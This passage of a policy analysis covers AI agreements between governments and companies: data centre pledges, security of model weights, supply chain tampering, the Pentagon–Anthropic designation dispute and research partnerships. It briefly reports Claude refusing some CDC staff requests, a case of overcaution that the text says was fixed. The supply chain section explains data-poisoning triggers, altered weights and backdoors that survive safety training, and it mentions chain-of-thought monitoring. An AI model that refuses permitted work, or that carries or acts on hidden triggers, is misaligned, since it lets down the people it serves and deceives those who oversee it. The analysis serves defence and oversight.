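| Computing capacity | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | 0 MW |
| Chips | 23,040 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | None running |
| Permanent jobs | 250 | None until it opens |

None of the announced 50 MW is in operation, and the grid connection is delayed by at least three years and perhaps eight or more. The project also has no customer, but Nscale told the BBC that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

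Responsibility is harder to assign because Nscale made the pledge, but the network company decides when power arrives. ITPro attributes Microsoft's exit to concerns about the power supply, while Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK* notes that the Telegraph gave no reason for it. Microsoft told ITPro that the decision "relates to a single site". The company could still spend the full $30 billion elsewhere in Britain, so a national investment total is a poor substitute for figures by site.

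Loughton also shows why the last step in the checklist matters. The British government promoted it as the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre, yet Microsoft was its only customer and expected to take all of the initial 50 MW. The chips would have been in Britain and under British law, but an American company would have decided who used them. A government that wants computing power for its own researchers or hospitals has to reserve a share of it in writing.

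The announced figures of 50 MW for 23,040 chips can be used to check other promises. They imply about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Stargate UK's first 8,000 GPUs would have needed about 17 MW, and 31,000 about 67 MW. Cobalt Park had about 35 MW, some of it presumably already in use, so the full plan depended on new capacity there or on sites the companies had not named. The estimate is rough because other chips use different amounts of power, but it can show early that an announced project lacks a site or a power connection.

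### Putting money and dates behind a promise

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed that large data centre projects pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a grid connection offer. They would get the money back when the site receives power and lose it if they leave the connection queue early, according to Ingham. For a 50 MW project like Loughton, the fee would be between about £11.9 million and £35.6 million.

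Ofgem puts the fee at 2.5% to 7.5% of average project costs, but it is only about 0.6% to 1.8% of Loughton's £2 billion. It would therefore deter a speculator with little money more than a well-funded company. On the terms Ingham describes, a developer that gave up because the network was years late would lose its fee even though it didn't cause the delay, so the final rules need an exception for that case. Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September 2026.

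A voluntary agreement can't impose such a fee, but it can make delays visible. The clause below would turn Australia's clause 4.1 into a forecast with a date and add the steps from the checklist. The numbers are placeholders.

> Each January, the company will give the department a five-year forecast of the computing capacity it expects to use in the country, in megawatts and by region. The department will publish the national total. Every six months, the company will publish the following for each data centre it has announced or agreed to use: the planning reference, the size, type and date of the grid connection, the megawatts energised, the number of chips installed, and the share of computing time reserved for domestic researchers and public bodies. If a date slips by more than three months or a main customer leaves, the company will publish the reason and a new date within 30 days. The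 company will require each operator to inspect servers on arrival, keep a register of chips by serial number, and show the register to the department once a year. It will notify the department of any change of operator at least 60 days in advance, or as soon as it learns of the change.

The register can stay confidential, since a list of where specific chips are would help a thief. The public figures reveal much less, and companies already announce most of them when they launch a project.

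## Supply chain security: models, software and dependence on one supplier

The inspections and registers that protect hardware do not protect the model, because thieves can copy its weights out of a data centre without touching a chip. Someone may also tamper with what the government receives. The supplier may change the service or stop providing it without committing a crime.

### Theft of model weights

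A frontier model costs a great deal to train, but its weights are stored in files that can be copied. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying the developer and remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Criminals could sell the weights, a rival could save the cost of training, and a foreign intelligence service could use the model for attacks. Employees are also a risk. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. He took designs rather than weights, but an employee with access to weights could steal those too.

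Developers protect weights mainly by keeping few copies and giving few people access to them. Most staff can work through software that returns a model's answers but not its weights. A company can also require two people to approve any direct access, and keep the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them.

Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave the site. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in total. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, and security staff would have that long to notice. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, since a thief could otherwise use several at once.

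*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways of attacking weights and sets out five security levels. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
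| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 without help from national security agencies.

The absence of a known theft does not prove that a company meets any security level, because the most skilled attackers can steal weights without being detected. A company that claims SL3 should be able to show which models and sites the claim covers, including copies held by cloud providers and governments. It should list its measures against RAND's benchmark for that level and explain any gaps. It should also hire outside attackers with SL3 resources, meaning ten experts working for months rather than two people testing for a week, and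 report whether they reached the weights.

Companies' published positions at the start of 2026 fell short of that. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced its "ASL-3" security standard, with more than 100 controls, including a limit on outgoing data. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the two are not equivalent. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for some dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not mean that Google has reached those levels.

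By June 2025, Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, had the highest American cloud security approvals for unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those approvals mainly concern protecting the government's data in the cloud, and do not show whether a state agency could steal the weights from the company's own training systems.

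### Tampering with what the government receives

An attacker can interfere with a model before, during or after training.

- Poisoned training data: the attacker publishes text that a developer is likely to collect, and the model learns a hidden response to a trigger phrase. In October 2025 UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. The trigger only produced gibberish and frontier models are larger, but the number of documents needed did not rise with size.
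- Compromised packages: AI systems rely on free software that outsiders maintain. In December 2024 attackers slipped code for mining cryptocurrency into releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package.
- Altered weights: in 2023 the start-up Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name very close to the original developer's. The model answered other questions normally.

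Model signing lets a recipient detect whether a model's weights have been altered since the developer signed them. The developer runs each file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. The recipient recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with a public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints no longer match. But a developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a trigger, so a signature is no evidence about whether anyone tampered with the model before it was signed.

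A bill of materials lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers, so when someone discovers that a package is flawed or compromised, the buyer can search the list instead of contacting every supplier. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the training datasets and any later training. Developers are often reluctant to name their data, for commercial and legal reasons, and a list can also be wrong. An agency can check the list by scanning the delivered software and comparing the results.

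Secure-development standards, most of which are guidance, cover how a company develops its product, such as who may change code and how the company tests it.

| Document | Status | When it binds a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022) and its AI supplement (2024) | Guidance; NIST published a draft update of the framework in December 2025 | When a contract requires it |
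| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) | Voluntary, with 13 principles | When a contract requires it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (January 2026), which builds on the British code | European standard, voluntary by itself | When a contract or law refers to it |
| Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool (version 1.0, April 2025) | Voluntary tool | When a contract requires signed files |

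The United States briefly went further than guidance and required suppliers to federal agencies to attest that they followed NIST's framework. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. An agency that wants an attestation or a bill of materials now has to write it into the contract.

A contract should also provide for testing on delivery. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and behaviour without Anthropic's supervision, according to the California court. The deployed model cannot change until someone replaces it. Signing would then show that the files in use are the ones that passed. Testing alone may miss a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built triggers into models, and the triggers survived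 standard safety training.

Agencies that use a model through the company's servers don't hold the model files, so they can't verify a signature on them. They can instead require the company to name the exact version behind each answer and give notice of changes. They can also run the same private set of questions every week to see whether the answers change.

### Dependence on one supplier

A department that builds its services around one model can lose those services if the supplier raises its prices, retires the model or restricts what customers can do. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its staff's requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

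A government can also ban the supplier. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Customers abroad face a similar risk. In June, American export controls took two Anthropic models off the market.

| Measure | What it protects against | Main cost | Check |
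|---|---|---|---|
| Exit plan | Any interruption, if there is time to carry it out | Staff time, and keeping prompts, data and tests in a form other models can use | Switch the service off for a day and time the recovery |
| Second supplier | Price rises, withdrawals and one company's use limits | A second contract and security approval; testing everything twice | The share of real work that the second supplier handles |
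| Escrow | Insolvency or withdrawal | The agent's fee, plus hardware and staff to run the model | Restore the model from the deposited files |
| Local hosting | A sudden cut-off or an unannounced change | Hardware, power and specialist staff | Disconnect from the company and see whether the service continues |

The exit plan is the easiest measure to put in place, and the others depend on it. Adding a second supplier is harder, mainly because approval takes so long. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to be cleared for secret work, so a ministry that starts looking after a dispute begins could wait far longer than a six-month transition allows. It should have the second supplier cleared and doing some real work before any dispute.

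In an escrow arrangement, an independent agent holds the supplier's files and releases them to the customer if a named event occurs. This is routine for ordinary software, but many developers of frontier models would probably refuse to hand over a copy of the weights. A promise to keep a retired version running for another year would be easier to obtain.

Hosting a one-terabyte model locally takes at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's H200. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours), excluding staff and a spare server, and would serve only a small number of users. Local hosting also leaves two of the risks in place. A model trained to refuse a task will refuse it on any computer, and a government ban applies wherever the model runs.

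### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War under the Trump administration) and Anthropic was about limits on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Those limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

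In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to meet national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

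Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the contract wording.

### What each side argues

The Pentagon first argues that soldiers may rely on a model in the middle of an operation, and that people could die if it refuses to work. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, which he saw as giving it a role in the chain of command. He was also disturbed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*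 (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon believes that Congress and the president set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own.

Choosing another supplier would not fully solve the problem the Pentagon sees, because its contractors also build products with Claude. Michael made this point on CNBC on 20 November, saying that the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers and that a tool they cannot use for their work is a risk to it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He claimed that Anthropic prohibits weapons development, but RedState's account of the case lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed.

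Anthropic bases its case on what its product can safely do. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, so "lawful" is too weak a limit. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the one in question. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a company that states its terms openly and lets the customer leave is not sabotaging that customer.

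### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to reduce supply chain risk, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" |
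| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | The exclusion stands |

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco had already temporarily blocked the government's measures. By August, the Pentagon had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a "backdoor". The court recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The government's only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and it linked this distrust to the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for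 speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

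Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in September depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it appears in a list beginning with sabotage. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions". The majority also found that the designation resulted from a failed contract negotiation, not from Anthropic's public statements.

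According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges in Washington only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. They relied partly on the refusals at the CDC. Lin had given the same episode little weight because the CDC was not using the government version and Anthropic had resolved the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In May she had told the lawyers that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

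The Pentagon's concern about reliability is legitimate, but its conduct weakens the claim that it had to act at once. It was still negotiating the day after the designation, and it used Claude to support operations against Iran, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. It may have had no ready substitute, which would also be a good reason to have a second supplier.

### Where the case stands

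On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

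The Pentagon may, for now, keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but lawyers differ on what contractors must do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the exclusion order as an active requirement. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says they don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. A contractor can sensibly find out where it uses Claude and wait for written instructions before removing it.

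### How the phrase changed its meaning

When Congress passed the older law in 2010, it was worried about attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Nobody in the 2026 case proved that Anthropic had tampered with anything or let anyone steal it. The remaining complaint was that Anthropic had attached conditions to its product that the customer rejected.

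That complaint is about dependence on a supplier, which is a real supply chain problem. Customers usually respond by negotiating or switching suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's reading lets the Pentagon treat the same disagreement as a security threat and also exclude the supplier from other companies' work. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

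The ruling also creates a conflict with safety agreements. Government testers examine safeguards such as training a model to refuse help with biological weapons, but on the majority's reasoning, a developer that does this is also manipulating the model. The Pentagon still has to show a reasonable national security concern, so not every refusal will lead to a ban. But a company can no longer assume that "supply chain security" in an American agreement refers only to thieves and saboteurs.

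Drafters can define the term and deal with use limits separately. The clause below suits a procurement contract, and its numbers are placeholders.

> "Supply chain risk" means theft of a model or its weights, unauthorised changes to them or to the software they depend on, or an unplanned loss of supply. A schedule lists every limit on the government's use of the model. Those limits are contract terms and are not in themselves a supply chain risk. The company will give 180 days' written notice before it adds a limit, withdraws a model or raises a price by more than 10%. If the parties cannot agree on a term, the company will continue the service on the existing terms for 180 days while the government moves to another supplier.

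A contract cannot remove a power that Congress has given the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would probably reject the schedule while Hegseth's order on lawful use remains in force. Other governments are freer to use the clause. It would give them six months to leave, and the company would know in advance which of its limits those governments had accepted.

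## Research: credits, early access and joint studies

A research commitment can be anything from free use of a model to a new building, so the label "research partnership" is little help in judging its value. It is more useful to look at what is provided. The table gives one announced example of each type of commitment.

| What changes hands | Example | Cost to the company | Gain for the public side | What could reduce its value |
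|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Anthropic's A$3 million for four Australian institutions | Computing, usually well below list price | A current model at no charge | Credits expire before anyone spends them |
| Early or priority access | Google DeepMind's science tools for British researchers | Computing and user support | A head start on researchers elsewhere | Everyone gets the tool soon afterwards |
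| Joint safety study | Google DeepMind with UK AISI | Researchers' time and some exposure of trade secrets | Evidence that outsiders cannot collect | The company can block publication |
| Usage data | Anthropic's Economic Index in Australia | Little, since the company collects it anyway | Early signs of how people use AI at work | It covers one company's customers |
| Staff time | Google DeepMind engineers for British departments | Salaries and delays to its own projects | Scarce skills | The company "may" offer them, for no stated number of days |
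| Laboratory | Google DeepMind's automated laboratory in Britain | A building, robots and staff for years | Local jobs and expertise | Outside scientists have no right to use it |
| Money | OpenAI's S$300 million-plus in Singapore | The full amount, if it spends it | Investment and jobs | The company may decide what to spend it on |

Cash would be the most useful to researchers, because they could spend it on a statistician, laboratory equipment or a rival company's model. Credits are much more common, but they can be spent only on the donor's product. OpenAI's money in Singapore is an investment in the country rather than a grant that outside researchers control.

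### What A$3 million in credits buys

The Australian MOU does not mention the credits, but Anthropic (2026) described the projects they would support. At the Australian National University, medical researchers are using Claude to analyse genetic sequences from people with rare diseases, and the computing school is building it into new courses. The Garvan Institute of Medical Research has two genomics projects, one of which would automate the slowest step in diagnosing children with rare genetic conditions. Murdoch Children's Research Institute is looking for ways to treat childhood heart disease. Curtin University's data science institute will use Claude in fields from health to law. The announcement does not give each institution's share of the credits.

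To see what the credits can do, a reader has to convert them into tokens. Anthropic's announcement treats US$50,000 as about A$72,000, so A$3 million is about US$2.1 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $20 per million output tokens, which it writes. If a project uses three input tokens for every output token, the average price per million is:

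(3 × $4 + 1 × $20) ÷ 4 = $8

The credits would therefore buy about 260 billion tokens, of which 195 billion would be input. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper takes about 125,000 tokens, so Claude could read roughly 1.6 million papers. The result varies considerably with the choice of model.

| Model | Average price per million tokens | Tokens for A$3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16 | 130 billion |
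| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8 | 260 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for batches of work that can wait | $4 | 520 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4 | 520 billion |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with short prompts | $0.20 | 10.4 trillion |

The number of tokens the credits would buy also depends on the type of work. A project that feeds in long genetic sequences and gets short answers might use nine input tokens for every output token. Opus 5.5 would then cost an average of $5.60 per million tokens, and the credits would buy about 370 billion.

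Newer models are often cheaper. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those prices, A$3 million would buy only about 70 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore get more from their credits by waiting for a cheaper model, as long as the credits don't expire first.

### What the credits cost Anthropic

The list price overstates the company's cost because it includes a large margin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of its $16.29 billion in revenue. At that rate, the Australian credits would cost Anthropic about US$0.3 million if the institutions used all of them.

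This is an average over all customers, and it leaves out the cost of developing the models. The ratio also changes quickly. In the first half of 2025, serving customers took about 88 cents of each dollar, so the same credits would have cost about US$1.8 million.

The cost could exceed US$0.3 million if Anthropic has no spare computing power. The company said in the filing that customers wanted more than it could supply, so free work for researchers may displace work for a paying customer. Anthropic would then lose what that customer would have paid, up to the full US$2.1 million.

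The value of credits to researchers depends less on what they cost the company than on what the researchers would otherwise have bought. An institute that had budgeted US$50,000 for AI and receives US$500,000 in credits saves US$50,000. The other US$450,000 in credits may be worth a lot or very little, depending on how much the institute values the extra work they allow.

### Unused credits

Unused credits don't benefit researchers or cost the company anything. If the four institutions used 40% of their credits before a deadline, they would have received A$1.2 million worth at list price, but Anthropic could still describe the programme as a A$3 million investment.

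Research often starts slowly, so researchers can lose much of a grant if the credits expire quickly. Anthropic usually gives scientists up to $20,000 in credits for six months, and it set the same period for rare-disease grants of up to $50,000 (Anthropic, 2026). The company has not announced an expiry date for the Australian credits. If they also lasted six months and the institutions shared them equally, each institution would have to spend about US$87,000 a month to use its full share, even while it was still writing software or waiting for ethical approval.

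OpenAI gives researchers a year to use its smaller research grants. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI does not restore expired credits, and researchers who move to another university cannot take their credits with them.

Anthropic described the Australian credits as part of its AI for Science programme. Under the programme's rules, updated in August 2026, Anthropic can cancel the programme at its sole discretion, and its liability to a recipient is limited to $1,000 or the value of the credits, whichever is less. Recipients must also take part in surveys and interviews, which the company can use for its own research. The four Australian institutions may have negotiated better terms. A government that wants to count credits as a deliverable should ask for those terms and for a regular report of the amount used.

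### Priority access and a laboratory

The value of priority access depends on how long one group can use a tool before everyone else. If British scientists get a tool in March and the rest of the world gets it in September, the British scientists have a six-month head start on publishing. A one-week head start would give them almost no advantage.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises British scientists priority access to the company's "latest AI for Science models and tools", a phrase broad enough to include future ones. The MOU names four, which Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues describe in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (2025). AlphaEvolve designs algorithms, AlphaGenome helps scientists interpret DNA, WeatherNext forecasts the weather, and AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents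 that works as a research collaborator.

AI tools can reach many researchers without a national agreement. Google DeepMind reports that almost 190,000 researchers in Britain have used AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, which it made freely available worldwide. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in any country.

Google DeepMind also has commitments elsewhere. Kohli and Lue described Google's agreement with the US Department of Energy, one of 24 the department made for its Genesis Mission. To settle who gets priority, a drafter could ask for a minimum number of research groups to have access a fixed number of days before general release.

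Building a laboratory costs Google DeepMind much more than opening existing tools to more users. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the laboratory it planned to open in Britain in 2026 would specialise in materials science. Its robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day in search of, for example, better batteries and room-temperature superconductors.

Even if the laboratory opens on time, it will belong to Google DeepMind, and neither the MOU nor the company's post gives British scientists time on the robots or a share in any discovery. At 200 materials a day, the laboratory would test 73,000 a year. The government could easily have asked for one in 20 of those to be reserved for universities, which would give them about 3,650 a year.

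### Usage data and a white paper

Anthropic's announcement of the Australian agreement makes a firmer commitment on usage data than the MOU itself. The company said it "will share" data from its Economic Index, while the MOU text that the Australian Government published refers only to the two sides "drawing on" the index.

Such data could show officials how people use AI at work before an official survey does. For example, it might show whether accountants ask Claude to check their work or to do it for them. But the index covers only Claude. If most nurses used another company's model, healthcare would appear to use very little AI. Anthropic had also already released some findings on Australia, including that Australians use Claude for a wider range of tasks than people in most countries. A commitment to share data is more useful if the government gets figures the public does not have, such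 as a breakdown by region and occupation, and an explanation of how the company produced them.

A white paper takes a few people's time at the company, and anyone can read the result. Singapore and Microsoft are planning one that, according to CNA, will examine what government agencies and infrastructure operators need from frontier models and what policies might apply to the companies that provide them. They expect the work to "culminate in a white paper" but have given no date.

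Microsoft sells AI services to the kinds of organisation the paper would advise, so it has an interest in the recommendations. It also knows how such services work, which is the reason to involve it. Singapore could limit the conflict of interest by inviting rival suppliers to comment before publication and by naming who drafted each part.

### The joint study with UK AISI

Google DeepMind's research MOU with UK AISI is separate from its broader agreement with DSIT. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company will share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AISI mentions data and ideas in its announcement, but not models. The difference may not matter much, since the DSIT agreement already promises the institute priority access to frontier models, but a reader cannot tell which document would govern a particular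 study.

Isaac and Larter's three subjects include chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another program looks for signs that a model is planning something harmful. They also include "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but still damages the user's wellbeing. For instance, a companion chatbot that does everything a lonely user asks might leave them with less reason to see friends. UK AISI's shorter list of initial subjects omits socioaffective misalignment.

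The third subject is the effect of AI on the economy. The researchers plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score and check them, and sort them by features such as complexity and how representative they are. They hope the results will help predict long-term changes in the labour market.

The two organisations had worked together since November 2023, mainly on testing, and had already collaborated with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on chain-of-thought research. A paper published in January 2026 may have been under way for a year, so studies that began after December 2025 are better evidence of what the MOU added.

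### Who controls the results

Neither announcement covers the four terms that largely decide whether joint research is independent.

A company that chooses the research questions can avoid uncomfortable ones. For example, it might agree to measure how well a monitor detects bad reasoning in an old model but refuse to test the model it is about to sell. UK AISI can study other questions outside the partnership, but it may lack the access it needs to answer them.

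Whether the public learns of a bad result depends on who has the right to publish it. If both partners must agree to each joint publication, either can block it. Companies do sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as Anthropic did when it was a partner in the 2025 study of poisoned training data. But the public cannot know how many studies went unpublished unless the partners announce each one when it starts.

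Governments restrict speech too. Members of NIST's AI research consortium sign a cooperative agreement that gives them a set paragraph for describing the consortium in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* tell members to make no other public statements about it and to send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. These rules do not explicitly ban publishing research, but a cautious university might ask permission before publishing anyway.

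Access to a model's internals lets researchers study more than its answers. Depending on the question, they may need its full reasoning, the calculations inside it, earlier versions or training records. A general promise of "access" could mean an ordinary customer account, so the agreement should list what the researchers will get.

Ownership affects what each side can do after the study ends. If Google DeepMind owned the work tasks from the economic study, UK AISI might be unable to use them to test OpenAI's models. If the company could train on the tasks, its later models might score well because the answers were in their training data.

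The clause below covers all four terms, with placeholder numbers.

> The Institute and the company will each choose half of the studies and publish the title and research question of each study within 30 days of starting it. The company will provide the access listed in the schedule, including the model's full reasoning, until the study ends. Either side may publish the results alone after giving the other 30 days to identify trade secrets and unfixed security weaknesses. Neither may delay publication by more than 90 days or require changes to the conclusions. The Institute will own the tests and data it creates and may use them on other companies' models. The company will not train on those tests or data, or reduce the Institute's access because of a study's results.

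If a serious weakness takes longer than 90 days to fix, the researchers can leave the details of the attack out of their paper.

### Access and dependence

The main argument for working with developers is that only they can supply some of the evidence. Outsiders can study models whose weights are public, but their findings may not hold for the most capable closed models. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits for its standard models. It reserves unreleased models for a few testing partnerships. At $8 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 125 million tokens, enough for barely more than one full attempt at the long network attack in UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview.

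Under the same programme, researchers can come to depend on the company they study. Those who test ways around Claude's safeguards still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the company can act against accounts that break it too often. They can get an exemption if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, who has to start the approval process. Anthropic has a good reason for these rules, since it can't easily tell researchers from attackers. But a researcher who needs an exemption next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. That could affect which questions they ask and how they word their conclusions, even if every result they publish is accurate.

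UK AISI is in a stronger position than a university team because the government pays its staff and several developers give it access. A company that cut off the institute after a critical paper would also attract attention. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and the institute needs each company's cooperation again for the next model.

Some research questions justify more dependence on the developer than others. Chain-of-thought monitoring is hard to study properly without the developer's help, but a national statistics office can study AI's effect on jobs by surveying employers and workers itself, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer. A government with limited bargaining power would do better to negotiate for access to the models' internals and fund the economic research itself.

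## Checking whether a commitment was delivered

A commitment is easiest to check when both sides agree at signing on what would count as proof that it was delivered. Without that agreement, someone checking a year later has to work from a vague text and whatever records people kept. The steps for checking are the same in both cases.

1. List the commitments. Give each promised act its own line, because one clause often contains several.
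2. Name a deliverable for each, such as a test report or a paid grant.
3. Fix the record that would prove it, and note who holds that record.
4. Choose who checks. It should be someone other than the party that made the promise.
5. Set a date. For an open-ended promise, twelve months after signing is a reasonable default.
6. Publish the result, including the commitments nobody could settle. Both sides should see a draft first so that they can correct errors of fact, and the checker should print their objections alongside the findings.

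A clause that passes the six-question test specifies the deliverable, the record and the date, but most clauses leave gaps that the checker has to fill. For example, the OpenAI MOU that DSIT published mentions a programme for sharing technical information only as an option. The programme is the obvious deliverable, but its absence would not prove that the company broke its commitment. A checker can still use it as a proxy, as long as they label it as one in the published result.

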